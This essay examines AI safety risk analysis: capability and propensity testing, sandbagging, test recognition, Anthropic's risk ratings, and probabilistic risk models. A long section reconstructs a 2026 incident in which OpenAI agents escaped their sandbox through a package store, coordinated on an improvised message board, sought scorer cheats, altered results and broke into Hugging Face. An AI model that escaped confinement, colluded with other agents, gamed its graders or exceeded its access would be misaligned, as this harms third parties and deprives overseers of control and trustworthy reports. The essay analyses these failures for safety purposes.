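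A reader of the forum post reasonably objected that false assumptions can do harm whether or not a system discovers them, as they did at the English reactor, whose computer understood nothing. The reader added that an intelligent system might notice an assumption was about to fail and do nothing about it, or even warn its operators. The reply was that the crucial assumptions are about the learning system itself, such as the assumption that a model trained only to predict text won't learn to plan ahead.

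This explains how learning could make an assumption false, but not why the model would take advantage of it. The model would have a reason to only if getting past the safeguard helped with something it is pursuing, such as finishing a task. Conflict is therefore possible, but developers have to test how often it happens because that depends on the model and the setting.

### What it costs to assume the worst

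Even if such conflicts happen, that doesn't mean developers should borrow their whole approach from security. Pope saw no reason to expect intuitions from computer security to predict which AI alignment research will be difficult or valuable. His critics answered that the useful part is the habit of asking how a proposal could break and what would happen if the AI thought about it. A developer can ask both questions about a safeguard and still spend most of her effort on better training.

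People on both sides often run together three different claims:

- *The model is an adversary.* This is about one model's actual goals, and it needs evidence that the model chooses to work against its safeguards.
- *The model might be an adversary.* This needs only a gap in the evidence that it isn't.
- *It is useful to assume that the model is an adversary.* This is a rule for designers, and it can be sensible even if the model is harmless.

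A bank can require two signatures on large payments without accusing its cashiers of theft. Similarly, a company that puts strict controls on its model hasn't shown that the model is dangerous. Showing that a model has no hidden goals refutes the first claim but not the last. Arbital says that a well-built AI "should not be an adversary", but calls this a large "if".

Treating an AI system as an adversary leads to false alarms and can limit or slow the system's work. Suppose one session in 100,000 involves a serious attempt to get past a safeguard, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of harmless sessions. In a million sessions, it will catch nine of the ten real attempts and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If each false alarm takes five minutes to check, staff will spend over 800 hours on them to find nine real attempts. Restrictions also affect the work itself, since an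 agent without internet access can't look anything up online, and one that has to wait for approval is slower.

Assuming that the model is an adversary can also make evidence useless. If the imagined adversary is clever enough to fake every result, good behaviour is no evidence of safety and no safeguard is ever adequate. This is an extreme form of the problem Herley identified in security claims. In practice, a developer can avoid this by assuming the model has bad intentions but measuring its abilities, and so treating it as an adversary with stated limits. This works only if the developer can measure those limits.

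### What a model can do, tends to do, and is allowed to do

The risk from an AI system depends on its capability (what it is able to do), its propensity (what it tends to do) and its access. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), serious sabotage would be very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people reviewed their work closely. It would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, though how plausible would depend on the models' goals and how closely people watched them.

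Testers measure a model's capability for a behaviour by asking for it. When they told Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, it did significantly better than earlier models, but this doesn't show that it would do so unasked. To measure propensity, testers give a model an ordinary task and see what else it does. In rare cases, Opus 4.6 sent unauthorised e-mails, and in internal pilot use it was too aggressive in acquiring login credentials. Anthropic attributes this to eagerness to finish the task.

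Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe worse behaviour in high-stakes simulations, where AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These case studies show that the behaviour can occur, but not how common it is.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found out by accident what agents would do on the real internet while it was testing seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), researchers identified 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents created false identities and deceived people who maintain real software. The researchers traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so dividing 19 by 122 would not give a valid rate.

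The software developer Simon Willison found this "entirely unsurprising". The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. He is right that this made the actions possible, but agents with such access don't have to use it this way, so access doesn't explain why they did. According to IT Brief UK, the institute's explanation is that the agent was persistently pursuing its assigned objective. This is the kind of conflict without malice that one would expect from the argument.

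The institute has also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against simulated targets. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket reports that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, against simulated open-source maintainers.

Results of such tests are easy to misread. Suppose one model completes an attack in 24% of runs and another in 6% (both figures are invented). It is tempting to conclude that the first is four times as inclined to attack. But the figures count completed attacks, so they combine propensity with capability:

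share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If both models had tried in 30% of runs, the first would have succeeded in 80% of its attempts and the second in 20%, so the whole difference would come from skill. If every attempt had succeeded, the whole difference would come from propensity. The combined figure may be enough for a company deciding whether to deploy the first model, but a company that wants to fix the problem would benefit from knowing whether skill or propensity contributes more.

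Socket also reports another simulation, in which monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times in 54,218 tasks, or about once in 1,600, compared with 73 times for Sol. However, they flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. A model's propensity to misbehave therefore depends on the task, the tools and the opportunities it has, and a developer has to judge which tests are closest to real use.

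### Tests that a model may recognise

A test of propensity is informative only if the model behaves during the test as it would outside it. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, summarises Anthropic's worry that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Suppose a model normally misbehaves in 5% of situations but never does so when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of cases, a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

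Capability tests have a related problem called sandbagging, where a model does worse than it could. Kumari reports that Anthropic gives two broad reasons for this. A model might be unwilling to behave dishonestly, and so do badly on a test of deception. Or it might have a misaligned reason, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing monitoring. In both cases, the developer may conclude that the model lacks an ability it has.

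Opus 4.6 reasoned openly about whether it was in training or a test about as often as its predecessor. Anthropic found that this had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on whether it cooperated with harmful requests. The company argued that more realistic tests, monitoring of real use, and tools for examining the model's internals compensated for this effect. These are reasonable remedies, but counting open remarks would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

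A model can also look worse because it believes it is being tested. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Each time, the instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had left the model connected. If the model believed the instructions, its actions are weaker evidence of what it would knowingly do to a stranger's computer. It still breached real systems, so a developer can't treat the model's beliefs about its situation as a safeguard.

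### Eight pathways to a rating

Anthropic's risk reports are an unusually detailed attempt to assess a model as a possible adversary. The February report lists eight pathways by which a model could raise the risk of a later catastrophe:

| Pathway | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Do slightly worse work than it could across much of the company's safety research |
| Targeted sabotage | Spoil particular pieces of safety research |
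| Code backdoors | Leave hidden weaknesses for a later misaligned model to use |
| Poisoned training data | Influence how later models turn out |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself out and operate outside the company's control |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running inside the company without oversight |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Damage their research |
| Sabotage within major governments | Distort their decisions |

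The report then makes four claims about Opus 4.6. The first is that models trained in Anthropic's usual way are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently. The second is that Anthropic's tests found no sign of such goals, and the third is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. The fourth is that the model isn't good enough at secret reasoning or long plans to do ambitious harm under the existing monitoring. The first three claims are mostly about propensity, although the third depends on a limit to capability. Anthropic doesn't think any of those three is sufficient alone.

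Some of the evidence is weak. Anthropic had an earlier Claude model score each of its training tasks from 0 to 100 on whether it might encourage a model to seek power. Apart from a few tasks where the scoring failed, none scored above 18. But nobody knows what a score of 18 means, and the judge came from the same family as the model under assessment, so it may miss the same problems. Anthropic admits that it can't rule out goals that appear only in particular situations, and notes that a test designed for another purpose revealed mildly worrying behaviour that its main assessment had not led it to expect.

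Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had given an older model, Claude Opus 4, practically the same rating in a practice report in October 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examined Claude Mythos Preview, including its ability to reason opaquely, keep secrets and act carefully and decisively. Three days later, Anthropic corrected the document to say that its mock attacks had tested one key component of the system for monitoring training, not the whole system. The correction matters because the untested parts may contain weaknesses.

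Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and has a more formal argument with eight claims. It divides misalignment into forms the company knows about, unknown forms that appear across many situations, and unknown forms that appear only in some. For each, the risk is a product:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

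The formula is true by definition, but it can hide how much the factors depend on each other. The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous form of misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and safeguards would let through 10% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.1% of the full harm. If the models do have covert capabilities, reassuring test results are weaker evidence, so the probability might be 5%, and monitoring is less effective, so perhaps 80% of the harm would get through. The expected harm is then 4% of the full harm, or 40 times as much. One wrong assumption would weaken several safeguards at once, as a common-cause failure does in a chemical plant.

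In August the rating rose to "low". Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its claims would still support "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. The rating rose even though its scope had narrowed slightly. The February version included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, which the August version leaves out.

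### What outsiders made of the ratings

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi goes through the August claims. He agrees with the "low" rating but distrusts much of the argument for it. Anthropic claims that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from unknown misalignment that affects many situations. He replies that such misalignment would be unknown only because it had escaped detection, so the safeguards would probably miss its effects too. He also doubts that a list of eight pathways is enough. Anthropic has thought hard about those eight, so its readiness for them is weak evidence of its readiness for a ninth. In the drone war game, the defenders failed to anticipate 11 of 21 attacks, which supports his doubt.

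His best point is that Anthropic might not notice a problem. Much of Anthropic's case depends on not having seen warning signs, yet it discovered the break-ins that happened during its cyber tests only when it went back through old records. According to details published in September, the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. That one dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic published its February rating of that model without knowing about it. The incident shows that a serious action could go unnoticed for about seven months, though it doesn't show that the model had a hidden goal. Anthropic has since scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad.

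Independent reviewers have mostly accepted the ratings while criticising the reasoning. Those who examined the sabotage case for Opus 4.6 agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. Their confidence also came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Model 2 won't have that kind of evidence because Anthropic plans to use it only internally.

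Anthropic's February report also gave a very low rating to the risk that AI might speed up research too fast for society to cope. A review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the report didn't adequately support that rating (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their METR review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR's verdict as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. A review based only on a company's report can find gaps in the argument but can't discover incidents the company missed.

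METR had much more access, including to extensive unpublished data, when it reviewed the August section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

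## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 examined as a system accident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, but nobody had told them to attack a real company. The case suits both kinds of analysis because some parts of the system broke and others worked as their designers intended.

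There are three main accounts of the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August. For METR's investigation, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

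### A message board in a software store

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally.

The trouble began during training on 8 May, two months before the attack, when an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It tried to get to the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they began using Artifactory as a message board.

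| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to Artifactory. Responders trace an alert to the run, but on-call staff advise that it needn't stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic knocks out Artifactory. Responders find the intrusion and rebuild the store, and the tests resume |
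| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and copy private data and code |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads the company to the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it didn't know which model was behind it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its own model was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

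OpenAI had begun stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, a few hours after the alert and before it knew of the connection. By the next day it had blocked new ones. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July it stopped training and using the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, nine days after making the connection, it found one more version in use, the last it has reported, and shut that down too.

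METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

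### What the agents were after

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. The company had reviewed about 17,600 logged actions, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A Hugging Face investigator told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also says the agents were looking for solutions.

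METR could read the agents' chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it acts, and thinks instead that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher, writes in a summary that they had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days looking for a way round this check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the cheat would have worked from the start.

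METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but didn't have time to check the results carefully. In this classification, 97 agents sought information about the scorer and 89 sought solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. An agent might want old test records for either purpose, so the figures suggest mixed motives more than a direct contradiction between the two companies' accounts and METR's.

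Hiding the solutions better would help with agents that were looking for them, but would do little about agents trying to get past a check that didn't exist. In STPA terms, those agents had a wrong process model of the scorer. Telling them there was no check would have removed that motive, but it would also have told them that cheating worked. It would be better to build the check and remove the tasks that nobody can solve.

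### The parts that combined

The reports describe at least seven components that contributed. The last column is an inference from what they say.

| Component | Contribution | Did it break? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Some had no solution of the intended kind | They were faulty from the start |
| Scorer | Checked the flag but not the method | No |
| Barrier to the internet | Relied on Artifactory, which had unknown flaws | Yes |
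| Barrier between agents | All of them used the same store | No, the store wasn't designed to keep users apart |
| Training | Rewarded some agents for cheating | No, but the rewards were misdirected |
| Monitoring | Watched networks and accounts, not the agents' reasoning | No, it raised several alerts |
| Staff | Let the June run continue and restarted the tests in July | No equipment failed, but the decisions were wrong in retrospect |

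The two barriers failed in different ways. Agents had to exploit flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, so an ordinary failure analysis could include that event. But they could leave each other messages using only the permissions that let them install software. This second failure resembles the English reactor accident, where a seemingly harmless rule became dangerous in combination with other conditions.

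Most of the pressure seems to have come from the impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) were never solved by any model, but that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47. Agents that had longer to work were also more likely to join the discussion.

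According to METR, the test's creators think 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve by the intended route. That would be at least 269 tasks, yet models have produced correct answers to all but 198. Either the estimate is too high, or models got credit for solving at least 71 tasks some other way, which a scorer that never checks the method would allow. Neither report draws this conclusion. If the second explanation is right, the test's scores also overstated the skill it was meant to measure.

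Training had taught the agents some of these habits. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine to change the time, and training rewarded it. OpenAI reports that this kind of probing increased over a training run that contributed to the research model. It also says the research agents had trained while the first message board was in use. OpenAI erased the board when it rebuilt Artifactory in July, but the model retained what it had learned.

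### Who could stop the tests, and what they knew

Together, the two reports give enough information to reconstruct a control structure, though neither includes a diagram of one. OpenAI's managers decided whether tests could run. Researchers chose the tasks and how long each agent could work. The test system started the agents and scored them, while the sandbox limited what they could reach. Scores, logs and security alerts passed back up this hierarchy, and on-call staff could have a run stopped.

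The message board added controllers that nobody had planned for. METR describes one agent that sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. The agents developed rules for holding and vetoing each other's actions. Some agents had little time left, and "recruiters" persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. One researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, which may be why they treated these requests as instructions.

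The following list sorts the reported events into STPA's types of unsafe control action. The sorting is an inference and does not come from the reports.

| Controller | Control action | Why it was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| On-call staff, 27 June | Stop the run | Not given, although responders had traced the activity to it |
| OpenAI, 7 July | Restart the tests | Given before the leaders of incident response knew what the message board meant |
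| Training system | Reward the agent | Given for cheating and probing |
| Test system, July | Let agents keep working | Continued for days on tasks that no model had solved |
| Incident responders, 19 July | Stop the runs | Given six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The clearest failure to act came on 27 June, when on-call staff let the run continue even though they already knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why. One plausible loss scenario is that hacking didn't look strange in a hacking test. Almost any alert from such a test has an innocent explanation, so staff need a rule defining which activity is out of bounds even there.

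Information about the message board also failed to reach the people who needed it. One team noticed the board in May, and responders saw it again in June, but OpenAI says that in early July its existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. They repaired the flaw that had given agents administrator access and let the tests resume without dealing with the agents' cooperation.

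The agents didn't warn any humans, though many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling a human. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. One raised the alarm on the message board instead. A channel for reporting problems to staff would be easy to add, but nobody knows how many agents would use it.

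In their reports, OpenAI and METR seem to disagree about whether the agents managed to falsify OpenAI's records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found altered results in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, though the alterations were all small, obvious tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs from the transcripts METR read, but neither organization says so. The disagreement matters because a monitor that reads falsified logs would have the wrong process model of the agents.

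### The adversary OpenAI planned for

OpenAI designed the sandbox to stop agents from making uncontrolled connections and to record their network activity. The company hasn't published a full adversary model for the test, so the middle column below is an inference from the safeguards it describes.

| | Adversary the safeguards suited | Adversary that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Separate agents, each on its own task | About 700 agents sharing tools and discoveries |
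| Goal | Solve the task, perhaps by an obvious shortcut | Find a way to fool the scorer on every task |
| Access | One sandbox and a package store | The store's administrator powers, the internet and stolen credentials |
| Persistence | Ends with the run | Leaves messages and tools that later agents can use |

The last row mattered again on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found material that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. They then broke into other parts of OpenAI's research systems, which set off the alert that finally led the company to Hugging Face.

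This adversary fits none of RAND's tiers. With about 700 members, it falls between OC4 and OC5 in size, but it was active for only a few days, like an OC1 amateur. It also started inside OpenAI's network, and nearly all its members were copies of one model rather than independent experts. Zhang's separate attributes would describe it better than a single tier, although that scheme deals with people who misuse AI.

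The copies also make it hard to extrapolate from a small trial. Only a few per cent of the agents in these tests joined the message board, and a message board can't form if a tester runs one agent at a time. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. OpenAI would therefore have learned little about what hundreds of agents would do together from testing one agent's capability and propensity.

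### Which analysis might have caught it

What follows is hindsight, so it is no better as evidence for these methods than the English reactor was for STPA.

Drawing a data flow diagram, the first step of STRIDE, would probably have been the easiest way to find the message board. The diagram would have shown every agent writing to and reading from the same store. The analyst would then have asked what one agent could leave there for another, even if she hadn't predicted that agents would cooperate.

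A fault tree would have shown how much depended on that store. An unknown flaw in Artifactory was enough to let out agents that had no internet access, so the flaw was a minimal cut set of one event. An analyst who treated flaws as random might still have judged that event too unlikely to worry about. But the search for a flaw was not random, because thousands of agents trained to find flaws had days to look for one.

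STPA would have been more useful for the decisions. Its question about stopping too late applies to the June alert. The study of a generic AI company found much the same weakness in the public documents, which name nobody responsible for pausing a model. An analyst might also have noticed that the scorer received no information about how an agent had obtained its flag, but she would have been less likely to guess the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer.

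These analyses would have produced many other findings too, and nobody can say whether OpenAI would have acted on the right ones. By 5 July, however, agents had already taken over the store, so the company didn't need a prediction. OpenAI responded much as Yudkowsky's ordinary paranoid would. It removed the shared credentials, blocked the known weak points and restricted what agents could ask the store to do. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store within two days. After the attack, OpenAI removed Artifactory from that research environment, so the tests no longer relied on agents being unable to find another flaw in it.

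### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it now puts high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network isolation and is extending its monitoring of the agents' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious warning is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. An hour would probably have been fast enough in July, since the agents took about half a day to get from their first command on a Hugging Face machine to wide control of its systems. But the rule will interrupt harmless tests, and staff who face many false alarms may become too quick to dismiss warnings.

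OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI strengthened the monitor knowing what had happened, so catching the same incident is an easy test. A better test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor's designers hadn't seen.

OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software of its public coding product cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the usual rate. The company had deliberately switched off its cyber filters because they would have hidden what the models could do, but that reason doesn't apply to every other safeguard. A monitor that allows attacks on the assigned target and stops an agent from attacking anything else needn't lower a score earned honestly.

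### Other tests that reached real systems

The four cases in which wrongly configured tests let Anthropic's models into real systems share some of these causes. Staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI relied on a barrier without continuously checking that it worked. Both companies also found out late. Anthropic discovered its cases by searching old transcripts, and OpenAI learned of the break-in after Hugging Face had gone public.

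Anthropic's models had been told that everything was a simulation, whereas many of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds and attacked it anyway. Accurate instructions might have prevented some of Anthropic's cases but would have helped much less at OpenAI. The UK institute's agents were meant to have internet access, so no barrier failed there, but they too went beyond their task in pursuit of an assigned goal. METR says that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

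According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to keep systematic records and investigate the most serious cases, ideally with independent researchers, to find out what drove the behaviour and how training produced it. METR's work at OpenAI only partly met that standard. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or how the company handled the incident. To get through the transcripts in time, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any.

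## Whether the risk can be given a probability

When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July 2026, its managers accepted some risk that agents would escape again. Nuclear engineers put figures on risks like this with probabilistic risk assessment. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). The analyst lists the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core, then estimates how likely each sequence is and how much harm it would do. She multiplies the chances of the steps to get the chance of a sequence. She then adds the chances of all the sequences, which works as long as they are rare enough that two hardly ever happen together.

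### What the multiplication assumes

Suppose an AI company has three safeguards against agents reaching the internet: a sandbox, a network filter, and a monitor that stops the run. Suppose also that each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 5% of the time a common cause, such as a stolen administrator password, defeats all three at once. Otherwise they fail independently, as before. The joint failure rate is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001), or about 5.1%, which is 51 times the 0.1% rate without the common cause.

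Making each safeguard ten times as reliable would hardly help, because the joint rate would still be 5.0%. Making the common cause half as likely would bring it down to 2.6%. So the company most needs to know the probability of the common cause, here 5%, which is also the hardest figure to estimate. Testing each safeguard separately won't reveal something that defeats all of them together, and an analyst can include in the calculation only the common causes she thinks of.

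### Flaws without a failure rate

Leveson objects, more basically, that design flaws and software errors have no meaningful failure rate. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out from the records of similar pumps. But the computer at the English reactor had a design flaw, not a worn part. It would have frozen the water valve every time a fault signal arrived just after the catalyst was added, and so would a hundred identical computers.

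A defender of probabilities could reply that the circumstances that trigger a flaw arise by chance. If the reactor is in the vulnerable state 1% of the time and gets two fault signals a year at random moments, it will have an accident about once in 50 years. The calculation is sound, but only someone who already knows about the flaw can do it, and she would do better to fix the flaw. Leveson's objection is therefore strongest for new software, whose flaws nobody has found yet, and weaker for a program that has run for years in unchanged conditions, since its record is some evidence about the flaws that remain.

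AI models rarely have such a record. Wisakanto and colleagues want to use probabilistic risk assessment for AI, but they accept much of the criticism. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts and combine their failure rates, as an analyst can with a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers. Developers also keep changing their models, and a model may fail in ways its designers didn't know about. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

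### An attacker who picks the weakest point

Security analysts add that past frequencies mislead when an adversary chooses where to attack. For example, a network might have ten entrances. Nine let an intruder through once in 10,000 attempts, and the tenth once in 100. If past intruders chose entrances at random, about 0.1% of recorded attempts will have succeeded, but an adversary who always chooses the tenth entrance will succeed about 1% of the time.

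An attacker who can make 5,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If he works out which entrance is weak, he needs only about 500 attempts for the same chance. The company's records are accurate, but they describe intruders who didn't know which entrance was weak.

The attempts also have to be independent. "A 0.1% weakness" might instead mean that one network in 1,000 has a hole that always works. If an attacker faces a single network, his first attempt then shows whether any attempt will work, and the other 4,999 don't improve his chances. An analyst who knows only the percentage can't tell whether repeated attempts help the attacker.

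Still, the calculation is useful to the defender. If each attempt really has an independent 0.1% chance of success, limiting the attacker to 50 attempts cuts his overall chance to about 5%. The company can compare the cost of that limit with the cost of strengthening the entrances.

### Why defenders want the numbers written down

Comparisons like this are the main reason to use numbers. Defenders of numerical estimates also point out that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. If a pause in testing costs $1 million and a break-in would cost $100 million, continuing makes financial sense only if the pause would lower the chance of a break-in by less than one percentage point. Managers who continue are acting as if they believed this, but nobody can challenge their estimate if they haven't stated it.

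*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by SaferAI, criticises AI developers for never measuring the risk itself. They typically test a model for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards if those capabilities exceed a threshold. Without measuring the risk, they can't know how much the safeguards reduce it, or whether the reduction is enough.

None of this justifies giving a probability without a model to support it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticizes the trend of quoting a personal probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. It claims no special knowledge of AI, but argues that people should examine the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind precise-looking figures. A good risk model sets out both, so this criticism is as much an argument for better models as it is an argument against numbers.

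### Estimating the cost of AI-assisted crime

SaferAI and its collaborators built nine such models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each one calculates an expected annual loss:

loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, if 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $100,000 of damage, the expected loss is $10 million. If AI raises all four factors by half, the loss rises to about $51 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. (These figures are invented too.)

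The modellers estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one has, so the modellers don't have to treat the steps as independent. The modellers first estimate a baseline without significant help from AI, mostly from historical data. The experts then judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of hacking tests. The modellers assume that attackers can use all of the AI's dangerous abilities and that no safeguards block them.

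Collecting these estimates takes a lot of work. The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. It has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so a full set is 50 estimates per expert. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons and gave a second set of estimates. For the other scenarios, a language model simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The modellers then used a computer to draw thousands of values from these ranges and produce a distribution of losses.

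In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss. Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more from it, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. These results are already old, since they predate the models that broke into Hugging Face.

The experts' uncertainty is at least as informative as the results. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI's tasks became harder. An expert who is far from the consensus has reason to give a wider range, but some did not. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, and the modellers suspect that this expert had overlooked the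 baseline.

The language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's. Such gaps arise easily because the total is the product of four factors. If one person's estimate of each factor is double another's, their total is 16 times as large.

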